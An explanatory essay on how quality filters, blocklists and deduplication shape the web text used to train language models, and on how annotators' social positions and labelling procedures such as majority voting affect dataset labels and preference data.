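FineWeb, a public English dataset from the company Hugging Face, has one of the best-documented recipes. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained more than 70 small language models to compare versions of the data at each step of the recipe.

| After this step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, a blocklist of adult sites, a language check and basic rules | 36 trillion |
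| Removal of near-duplicates | 20 trillion |
| More rules on punctuation, repetition and line length | 15 trillion |
| A filter for educational value (released separately as FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

Before any of this, a crawler has to find the pages by following links and saving copies. FineWeb uses 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, which can't copy the whole web and gives priority to well-connected sites. It ranks them by harmonic centrality, which for a site x is

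H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A newspaper that thousands of sites link to scores high. The crawler is likely to copy less of a small town's forum, because it scores low. Sites are therefore first judged by their links, before any software examines the text.

C4, which comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, is geographically lopsided. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that 51.3% of sampled pages were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, because many sites rent space abroad. C4's filters also affected the mix.

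Once software has extracted the text from a page's code, a classifier estimates the probability that it is English. FineWeb includes pages that scored at least 0.65, while C4 includes only those that scored at least 0.99. Blocklists remove whole sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one that has about 3.7 million entries for adult content and is usually used to control what pupils can open at school.

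Rules then remove pages based on their layout. Penedo and colleagues discarded a page if 12% or fewer of its lines ended in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters, or if repeated lines made up at least 10% of the page. These three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They mostly remove lists of links and keywords, but two of them would also remove a poem written in short, unpunctuated lines.

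Removing duplicates sounds purely technical. FineWeb's software breaks each page into five-word sequences, computes 112 hashes from them, and sorts the hashes into 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 hashes match in any group. If J is the share of the two pages' distinct sequences that appear in both, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

This comes to about 5% when J is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and almost 100% when it is 0.9.

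Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. To their surprise, the surviving tenth of one old snapshot made a worse training set than the deleted part, and contained more adverts and lists of keywords. They then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which worked better. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, so even the way duplicates are removed gives extra weight to some writing.

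### The filter for GPT-3

The most influential early quality filter is the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it in an appendix. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish favoured sources from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. These sources included Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users' votes.

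Because nobody had labelled the Common Crawl pages as bad, the classifier learned to recognise text that resembled Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and its makers treated that resemblance as quality.

The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. OpenAI kept the page if a random number exceeded 1 − s, drawing the number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9. In the software that OpenAI used, this distribution starts at zero, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Substituting 1 − s for x gives a page's chance of survival:

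P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

*The Pile* (2021), which documents a public text dataset, reports using the same rule with a parameter of 3. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Score s | Chance of survival, parameter 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of survival, parameter 3 (The Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

OpenAI used the random draw to keep a few pages unlike the favoured sources. Brown and colleagues set the draw's parameter to 9 to match the scores that WebText received. The Pile used 3 to reach its target size, so how good a page had to be depended partly on how much text the dataset needed.

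Filtering and removing duplicates cut OpenAI's Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of its original size. OpenAI also added the favoured sources to the training data directly and repeated them more often, which gave them a second advantage. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but only 44% of the filtered web text.

### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), following OpenAI's description and using public substitutes for the unpublished sources. They then scored 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful because they are all the same kind of publication, and researchers can learn a good deal about the people near a school from its postcode.

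Schools scored higher if they were larger or in places that were richer, more urban and better educated. Each effect was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, these factors and the type of school explained 14% of the variation between schools.

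Because the survival rule is steep, small differences in score can have a large effect on an article's chance of survival. The study's figures imply a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county, if the urban school's area also has homes worth four times as much and 40 percentage points more graduates. If the rural school's articles scored 0.20 and the urban school's 0.31, the filter would keep about 0.5% of the rural school's articles and 0.9% of the urban school's, nearly twice the share.

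It is less clear why articles from wealthier schools score higher. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and each doubling of length added 9 points. The main comparison of schools didn't hold topic or length constant. Wealthier schools may publish longer, more political articles, in which case the filter would be selecting for subject matter and only indirectly for social class.

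Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of good writing. It gave about the same scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English-language exam, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and varied far more with the essay question. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction. These results are strong evidence that the filter doesn't measure accuracy or literary merit, although a developer might still want text that resembles an encyclopedia.

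A larger study supports the explanation by topic. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. They ran another page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English. One quality filter used pages linked from Reddit as its model of good text. Keeping only the tenth of all pages that scored highest on this filter would keep 43% of pages by game developers and 34% of those by software engineers. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth would remove 31% of pages by home inspectors. A filter modelled on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages by sopranos and composers, and low scores to those by wedding planners.

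A site's topic affected its scores more than most of its other characteristics did. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relation was small. Some results go against the idea that filters simply favour the powerful. Individuals scored higher than organisations under every filter, which surprised the researchers, and a country's economic output had no significant relation to its scores.

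The language check also had social effects. One widely used program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although the researchers had already limited the collection to pages that were probably English. Such programs had trouble with names of people and places, and with pages that carried the same text in two languages. Pages from Asia still got the lowest English scores when Lucy and colleagues held topic and length constant. They tested each filter separately, so their figures don't show what happens when a developer applies several in a row.

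### Word blocklists and African American Language

C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, since a long page has more chances to contain one of the words.

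Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. When they read a sample of 50 deleted pages, 36% of those that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

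They also estimated each page's variety of English, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Meanwhile, the rules intended to select natural English let through machine-translated patents from Google's patent site, C4's largest single source. Up to about a tenth of the patents from that site were machine translations.

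In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for the same variety in 12 open datasets. They call it African American Language. It has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Using the same classifier, they found that it made up 0.007% of pages in RedPajama and no more than 0.18% in any other collection of general text. In C4, the blocklist cut the number of such pages by 37%, close to the earlier estimate.

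Three native speakers then checked 1,054 of the texts, and their answers weaken some of these figures. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts the classifier had rated 50–60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those rated at least 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share in these datasets may therefore be even lower than reported, unless the classifier also misses many genuine examples. The 42% removal rate also partly reflects keyword lists and lyrics, which are likely to contain blocklisted words whoever wrote them.

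The same difficulty affects the test of 16 automatic filters. On web text, 13 of them were more likely to remove pages classed as African American Language than pages classed as White Mainstream English. Deas and colleagues chose pages that the classifier rated as at least 80% likely to belong to each variety, but most of the C4 texts in that range had been false matches. The African American pages were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters give short texts lower scores.

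A second test used reliable sources, including transcripts of real conversations. Most filters scored the conversations higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, but the researchers had no matching set of conversations in mainstream English. The study is convincing about how little African American Language these datasets contain, but less convincing about how much of the shortage the filters cause.

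Restoring everything the filters removed wouldn't necessarily represent speakers of African American Language well. At least 12% of the pages classed as African American Language in C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. Among the texts where annotators found features of the language, they thought 51% were probably not by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating the style in advertising.

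### Filters for educational value

Newer filters often rely on a language model's ratings of pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The ground truth consisted entirely of Llama's ratings, with no human judgments.

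FineWeb-Edu's filter improves on GPT-3's in one respect, which is that its makers wrote their standard down in words, so anyone can read it and disagree. But the standard is narrow. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about teaching and history and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel.

Penedo and colleagues also compared how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational value, predicted other kinds of text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while those trained on FineWeb were better at predicting African American tweets, as well as Reddit, 4chan and misogynist forums. Filtering by a single score for educational value thus lowers the share of both a dialect and extremist forums. Deas and colleagues estimate that the share of pages classed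 as African American Language is about thirty times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb.

Reddit votes also remain influential. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to compare ways of filtering text, describes a classifier whose examples of good text include Reddit answers with at least five points. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) reports that these answers come from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and that the other good examples come from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and replies. Developers still use filters of this generation. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, lists FineWeb-Edu among the sources for a new model.

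### Moving a filter to another language

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 10,000 Portuguese pages that GPT-4o had rated using a translation of FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on Portuguese examples. F1 combines precision (the share of chosen pages that are correct) with recall (the share of correct pages that are chosen).

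The failure may be worse than the score of 0.48 makes it appear. The English classifier had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.50. These seem to be averages over the educational and uneducational pages. If so, a program that rejected every page would score about the same, because only about a tenth of the pages were educational. A developer who applied this filter to a multilingual collection might delete nearly all the Portuguese without noticing.

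Almeida and colleagues got mixed results when they filtered Portuguese pages with rules written for English. One well-known set of rules removed about 20% of the pages and made the model slightly worse than no filtering. Rules adapted from C4 removed about 43% and helped, at least until the remaining text ran out and training began to repeat it. They also found that a language model could give inconsistent answers when asked to rate "quality" in general, so they asked about narrower properties, such as scientific content.

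Other filters transfer better between languages. Seto and colleagues used software that represents sentences with similar meanings in a similar way, whatever the language. With it, they trained a filter to recognise informative pages using only English examples, and the filter improved models' scores in French, German and Chinese by 2–4%.

English text can't be used to determine which facts matter to Chinese readers. In most of their experiments, Seto and colleagues treated FineWeb-Edu as the high-quality dataset. When they tested models on a Chinese exam, they reclassified it as the low-quality one because it covered too few of the exam's topics, though the text was the same apart from translation.

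Makers of filters in other languages also add local judgments. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish filter that was instructed to always score gambling and adult pages 0, and adverts and property listings below 3. Few people would object to the score for gambling pages, but property listings are a good source of everyday words for rooms and neighbourhoods.

### Whether better scores justify a filter

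Developers argue that filtering produces better models for the same amount of computing, and the evidence for this is good. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on 350 billion tokens each. On the MMLU exam, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% and the one trained on FineWeb scored 33%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance grew by half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model needed only 38 billion tokens to match the MMLU score that a model trained on the next-best public dataset reached after 300 billion. Since training costs rise with the number of tokens, a small laboratory could save most of its training budget.

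Stricter filtering doesn't always produce a better model. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) applied a replica of the GPT-3 filter at six strengths, trained a model on the same amount of text from each, and tested the models on 13 tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. The strictest setting discarded 93% of the pages, less than the nearly 99% that OpenAI removed.

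Gao suspected that the filter selected text that resembled its favoured source, pages popular on Reddit. If it were selecting good writing in general, stricter settings should have increased the share of text resembling books and medical abstracts, but both shares eventually fell. This is some of the clearest evidence that a quality filter can discard useful text because it differs from the favoured source, though Gao tested only one filter.

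The benchmarks used to judge which text is "better" also favour certain kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues selected eight, mainly because small models gave steady, above-chance results on them. They acknowledge that all eight are academic tests and that a set closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. The filter and the benchmarks are especially closely matched in FineWeb-Edu, where they looked for pages that teach school subjects and then reported the largest gains on school-style questions.

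This is partly circular, but the gains are informative. Llama rated pages without seeing the exam questions, and the resulting models could have learned nothing from the pages it rated highly. The experiment shows that lesson-like text helps a model answer exam questions. It doesn't show that such text is better for every purpose, and the makers' tests suggest it isn't. They chose a cut-off of 3 as the best compromise between the knowledge exams and other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

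Benchmarks can also make excluding data seem harmless, as ImageNet scores did for image models trained only on English captions. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual language tests draw on exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language.

Cleaning and preference are at least partly separable, because a developer can remove a lot of broken pages without also selecting for an encyclopedic style. *Dolma* (2024), another open dataset, used only rules instead of quality classifiers, and this still improved a small model compared with no filtering. The rules also left the proportions of more and less Wikipedia-like text unchanged, which the paper describes as surprising.

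Researchers could test whether a filter reflects a social preference by scoring pairs of texts that match in content, length and genre but are in two different varieties of English. A consistent gap in scores would show that the filter responds to the variety itself. Testing whether the excluded text is useful would require training two models. Researchers would restore to one model's training data the pages from a certain group that the filter had rejected, and to the other's an equal number of other rejected pages. They would then evaluate both models on the standard exams and on a test based on what that group asks of a language model.

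If the first model did as well on the exams and better on the group's own test, the filter had been excluding useful text. If it did worse on both, the filter was justified, at least for those pages. If it did better on the group's test but worse on the exams, the developer would have to choose which users to serve.

The research so far covers only parts of this experiment. Gururangan, Lucy, Deas and their colleagues measured which pages filters reject, but didn't train language models on the results. Gao trained models but didn't compare social groups. Penedo and colleagues came closest. They found that a model trained on the educational version was worse at predicting the next word in African American tweets, but this doesn't show whether it was also worse at understanding requests. Developers of openly built models such as Apertus disclose their filters, but most leading companies keep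 theirs secret, so outsiders can't run the experiment on the filters that affect the most people.

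## Impartiality and positionality

A quality filter scores each page according to somebody's idea of good writing, but the score doesn't identify whose. Annotation often works the same way. Several people look at a photograph or a comment, software merges their answers into one label, and the label enters the dataset as ground truth. Dataset makers who value impartiality want the label to be the same whoever the annotators are. Critics reply that annotators' judgments always depend on their positionality, meaning their social position and background.

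### What "objective" can mean

People who call a label objective may mean any of these things:

- Whoever chose it had no stake in the outcome.
- Different people, working separately, chose the same one.
- It reflects no point of view.

A label can easily pass the first two tests and fail the last. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "presstitute", a term of abuse in India that American software may miss. Five annotators in Ohio would probably all label a comment containing it harmless. They would have nothing to gain from that label, and they would agree because none of them knew the word. Conversely, supporters of rival football teams have a large stake in whether the ball crossed the line, but they may still agree that it did.

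Sometimes points of view differ only because people have different purposes. According to an MIT Media Lab web page, a tomato is a fruit to botanists and a vegetable to nutritionists. Both groups are right, and even a larger panel of annotators could not decide which label to use without knowing what the classifier is for.

Donna Haraway's essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988) is the classic attack on the idea of having no point of view. Haraway, a feminist scholar of science, used vision as an example. An eye sees from somewhere, and so does a satellite or a microscope, which somebody built to show certain things. Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick", but rejected relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, just as strongly. A person who claims to see equally well from everywhere also avoids answering for any particular view. For Haraway,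 objectivity is partial knowledge whose origin others can locate and question. Haraway also did not think that people with little power automatically see correctly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute draws practical questions for data scientists from the essay, such as whom to look with and which instrument to use.

If researchers' values influence their work, they may find only what they hoped to find. Elizabeth Anderson answered this worry in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004) by distinguishing two uses of values. Researchers can use them to choose a question, the concepts and the kinds of evidence worth collecting, or they can use them in place of evidence. Only the second use makes research unreliable. Anderson compared studies of divorce. A researcher who thinks of divorce as damage will look for harm, while one who thinks of it as a transition will also ask what people gained.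 The latter design is better because it can find both good and bad effects. Anderson therefore judges a study by whether it could have produced an answer the researchers didn't want.

Anderson's argument allows researchers to have commitments, as long as their procedures can return an unwelcome answer. This test works well on datasets. The researchers who built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark cared whether face software failed on darker-skinned women, but their concern didn't determine the result, because the software could have passed. A labelling form that offers only "male" and "female" fails the test, because it can't show that two categories are too few, however neutral its designers feel.

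### How labelling procedures remove perspective

Dataset makers usually begin by giving annotators written instructions that define each label and the cases it covers. They may then mix in "gold" questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance, and exclude anyone who gets too many wrong. Many also drop annotators who often disagree with the rest. Finally, they take a majority vote.

Each step catches careless work but can also remove people who see things differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of the annotators belong to a group that always disagrees with everyone else about certain comments. If 3 of 10 gold questions concern such comments and the pass mark is 80%, nobody in the group can score above 70%, so all of them lose access to the job. The chance that two randomly picked annotators agree about these comments then rises from 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) to 100%. Many teams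 report agreement as a measure of quality, but no label has become more accurate.

Now suppose that the group stays and five annotators label each comment. The group's view wins only if at least three of the five belong to it:

10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A group that makes up 20% of the annotators therefore decides about 6% of the labels on which it disagrees with the rest. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers.

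| Annotators per comment | Labels that follow a group of 20% | Labels that follow a group of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% |
| 11 | 1% | 25% |

Paying more people to check each comment is normally a sign of care, but here it silences the group further.

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for majority voting. If annotators have no real disagreement and each makes a random mistake 20% of the time, a five-person vote is wrong in only 6% of cases. That works very well for a question such as whether a picture contains a cat. But random mistakes and differences in outlook can produce identical vote counts. Telling them apart requires the individual answers, which a team leaves out when it publishes only the winning label. Mistakes are scattered across people and items, while differences in outlook recur among the same people on the same kinds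 of item.

More elaborate methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight their votes accordingly. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object that this treats people as "noisy sensors" whose disagreement is a fault to correct. A method that judges reliability by agreement with others will tend to give annotators in the minority even less weight. But Munir and colleagues go too far in writing that high agreement requires eliminating dissenting people or labels, because a team can also raise agreement by clarifying a confusing instruction.

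### Who decides what a label means

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines the people who give annotators orders, whereas much research on annotation bias looks for its source in the annotators. The researchers spent several weeks in 2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. They also conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of similar companies elsewhere and with staff at a computer-vision company in Berlin.

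One client of the Sofia company wanted labels for photographs like those on a mobile phone. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, assign it to an age band, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, where most of the company's workers came from. The annotator who ran the job, under the code name Ali, said that nobody had asked him about it and that everything was clear. The company's founder said of its clients that, when in doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

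Clients influenced annotators even when they gave no instructions. In Buenos Aires, a prospective client asked annotators to invent their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The annotators wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a category, but they worried most about what the client expected. The team's quality analyst described trying to guess "what the client would value the most". At both companies, workers usually took questions to their superiors instead of discussing them with each other, and informants defined quality as doing what the client expects.

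Miceli and colleagues interpret this using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that others accept as natural. Their evidence that clients set the categories is strong. It is harder to show that annotators accept a category because of power, since they may also call a label obvious because it is obvious, as is mostly the case when they outline a dented car door. Many of the interviews in Sofia also took place in limited English, which led some people to oversimplify their answers, so limited vocabulary may partly explain a remark like "everything is clear".

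Instructions still leave some decisions to annotators. The client in Sofia listed "Latino" without saying what a Latino face looks like, so each annotator had to decide. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies. They found that workers bring their own understanding of identity to both collecting and labelling images, and that social biases can result when a client's instructions ignore this.

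The client's staff have positions too. For *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) interviewed technology workers in the computer-vision industry and found that these workers build their own ideas of identity into products, often without foreseeing the effects on people whose lives differ from theirs. Few dataset makers in the 2021 study of vision datasets reported their annotators' demographics, and doing so would have supplied only part of the missing information. For example, a reader who knew the age and gender of Ali's team would still know nothing about who wrote the list of seven ethnicities.

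An annotator's position can also be a source of knowledge. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), the social-work researcher Desmond Patton and colleagues compared how graduate students and experts who knew the community labeled tweets connected with gangs in Chicago. The two groups disagreed about some of the tweets. An outsider can easily mistake a line from a local song for a threat, and if police act on that label, somebody could lose their freedom. When a disagreement arises because the students don't know the community, the experts are probably right and the students need more context, so averaging their labels would be a poor compromise.

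### Measuring whose judgments a dataset matches

Santy and colleagues tried to measure the positionality of a dataset. In a precursor to this work, *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (2022), Cambo and Gergle proposed that data scientists examine and disclose the discretionary choices in their models. Santy and colleagues had volunteers on a website for online experiments relabel 300 everyday actions from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 statements from DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had supplied 16,299 annotations.

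For each group, the researchers averaged the members' ratings of each item and measured how closely these averages followed the dataset's own labels. They used Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation.

| Annotators | Ratings of social acceptability | r with Social Chemistry | Ratings of hate speech | r with DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
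| Lived longest in "Confucian" countries | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |
| Native speakers of English | 7,338 | 0.76 | 3,622 | 0.70 |
| Native speakers of other languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 1,020 | 0.46 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. They also report that the datasets align less well with non-binary people than with men and women.

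The very unequal numbers of ratings make some of these comparisons unsafe. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings for each action, so their individual quirks mostly cancelled out. Latin Americans supplied less than one. If α is the agreement between members of a group, the average of k ratings has a reliability of roughly

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

and random variation multiplies the correlation by the square root of this number. For the English-speaking group (α = 0.51), that lowers r by about 2%. For the Latin Americans (α = 0.33), it lowers r by over 40%. A Latin American group that matched the dataset exactly as well as the English-speaking one would therefore score about 0.44, almost the same as the 0.45 in the table. So the figures don't show that Latin Americans judge these actions differently.

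The language gap is more robust. The same rough correction removes about a third of the difference between native and other speakers of English for social acceptability and about half for hate speech, but a clear difference remains in both. Among the unexpected results, Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, matched White annotators less closely than any other ethnic group in the study, though it did not match any group very well.

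The researchers chose items they expected people to disagree about, so the results probably exaggerate disagreement in the datasets as a whole. They concede that demographic groups are a crude stand-in for positionality, because people of the same age, country and religion can hold quite different beliefs.

Munir and colleagues started with 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 346 in which annotation was a substantive part of the work. They conclude that majority votes and agreement scores routinely cause minority judgments to be treated as noise, and that workers who fear losing pay try to guess what the requester wants. They also describe a study of jury learning, a method that lets developers choose whose judgments a toxicity classifier should follow. Changing the composition of the jury left most classifications the same but changed 14%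 of them, which is a lot for people whose comments a site would delete or keep as a result.

The review is more useful as a guide to the criticism than as a survey of practice. It doesn't count how many dataset makers use majority voting, and its search terms included "epistemic justice". Only 18 of the 346 papers come from NeurIPS, although NeurIPS supplied more than half of the original 30,897.

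### The data that trains assistants

Companies train chat assistants partly on preference data, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators (or, increasingly, other models) compare answers and pick the better one. Since people disagree about what makes an answer good, annotators' perspectives could matter a great deal.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examines which values such data contains. Five researchers hand-labelled 6,501 examples from a public Anthropic dataset with one of seven values each. The largest categories were information seeking (37%) and wisdom or knowledge (31%), and the smallest was justice and human or animal rights (3%). The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole dataset and two others. In a hand check of 500 results, the classifier was right 84% of the time. It assigned the justice category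 to 1.76% of the Anthropic data and 0.04% of a dataset that OpenAI had used to train a model to answer questions from web pages.

These figures are weaker evidence of annotators' preferences than they seem. The Anthropic data pairs each answer an annotator chose with one the annotator rejected, and training teaches a model the difference between them. But the share of each value was almost identical in the chosen and rejected answers. Wisdom or knowledge accounted for 33.8% of the chosen answers and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. Each example includes the user's side of the conversation, which is largely the same for both answers, so the classifier was probably responding mainly to what people had asked about. Consistent with this, Obi and colleagues classified a question about which military branch has the most personnel under wisdom, and a question about buying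 a slave under justice.

The audit shows that this data gives a model few examples of conversations about rights, which could matter for a legal assistant. It also found chosen answers that few people would defend, such as a reply that complied with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women. To learn which values annotators rewarded, a researcher would have to compare the two answers in each pair and check, for instance, whether annotators tended to pick the more cautious one.

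Human judgment may be harder to find in newer data. Munir and colleagues describe a shift in which a model proposes a label and a person only checks it. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so the final label may look like a human judgment while mostly repeating the model's. When models do all the judging, the review reports, their judgments tend to favour the perspective of managers and decision-makers over that of the people affected. In reflexive annotation, a proposed alternative, annotators add a note on how their own position influenced each label. They could not do this for millions of comparisons at the usual speed.

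### Whether "positionality" should replace "bias"

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that "bias" is the wrong word for much of what language models do. Calling something biased implies that it departs from a standard. For a system that approves loans, the law or a comparison between groups can supply that standard. They see no such standard for a model that writes a story or discusses a religion, so calling its output biased wrongly suggests that an unbiased version exists. They would rather ask what position the output comes from. Unlike a deviation, a position is something a developer can state and own, and other people can dispute.

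In their account, a model's position builds up in layers. Somebody selects the text, annotators rate answers, a company writes rules for the model's behaviour, and another company may add instructions before a user types anything. At every layer they distinguish the position of the people involved, the behaviour those people intended and the behaviour that resulted. C4's word blocklist shows how the last two can differ, since its makers meant to remove offensive pages but also removed a large share of the pages in African American English.

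Murray-Rust and colleagues also argue that a model trained on so much human writing still offers a view from somewhere, not from everywhere, because particular people chose the corpus, filtered it and rated the answers. They admit that it may seem odd to apply to a machine a concept that marginalised people developed to explain why others didn't believe them. They answer that language models have the opposite problem, because people believe them more than they should.

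They are right that writers on bias often leave the standard unstated. One survey they cite found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition. But open-ended output doesn't rule out standards. A researcher can ask a model for reference letters for a man and a woman with the same career and compare the two. And anyone who disputes a position needs some standard for saying that another would be better. "Bias" seems to suit cases where people accept a standard and the data fails to meet it, and "positionality" cases where they disagree about the standard itself.

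A tumour label belongs mostly to the first kind. Whether a growth is malignant doesn't depend on who is looking at the scan, and a tissue test or the patient's later history can show that a whole panel of doctors was wrong. Perspective still affects some decisions, such as how doctors name borderline growths or how much worse they think it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. Majority voting can also fail here. If one doctor in five has the training to recognise a rare tumour and the others all misread it, a five-person vote will be right about 6% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. The remedy is to order the tissue test, because the majority's misreading is an error and not a point of view that the dataset should preserve.

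A hate-speech label mixes facts with values. One statement in the NLPositionality study was "Justice for yellow man lol". The Asian, Black and Latino volunteers who rated it called it hate speech, while White volunteers were on average unsure. Some of that difference may come from knowledge, since people who have been the target of an insult recognise it sooner, and an explanation might change the others' minds. But two people who understand the words can still disagree about whether a sneer is hateful or merely rude. A website's operators still have to choose a rule, and they should say whose judgment it follows.

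Gender labels are the hardest case for impartiality. Five impartial annotators may all label a photograph "female" and be wrong about how the person identifies, because a photograph doesn't show that. Adding annotators from other backgrounds wouldn't help. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) found that face databases nevertheless present race and gender as indisputable. A dataset maker can ask the people in the pictures how they identify, drop the label, or rename it "gender as annotators perceived it". The renamed label would describe the annotators' perception, and their agreement is good evidence of that.

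### Statements of position and their critics

Many social scientists include a positionality statement in their papers, a short passage on who they are and how that may have affected the work. Santy and colleagues recommend that people who build datasets and language models do the same. Critics object that such statements become a ritual, expose their authors, and give no guidance on what to change.

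Recent papers suggest that the first objection is fair to some statements but not to others. *Abstracted Away* (2026), about AI research communities, lists its three authors' identities, including that one is queer and one is disabled, and says that their experiences make them attentive to power and exclusion. A reader can't easily tell from this which finding might have come out differently. By contrast, *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of people who organise workers in the American technology industry, says that its authors include former technology workers and that their university positions probably affected who would talk to them and what people said. A reader can use that to ask, for instance, whether the study missed organisers who distrust universities. Santy and colleagues describe themselves as computer scientists who assume that positionality "can be characterized, fixed,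 and quantified", and this assumption is the weakest part of their method.

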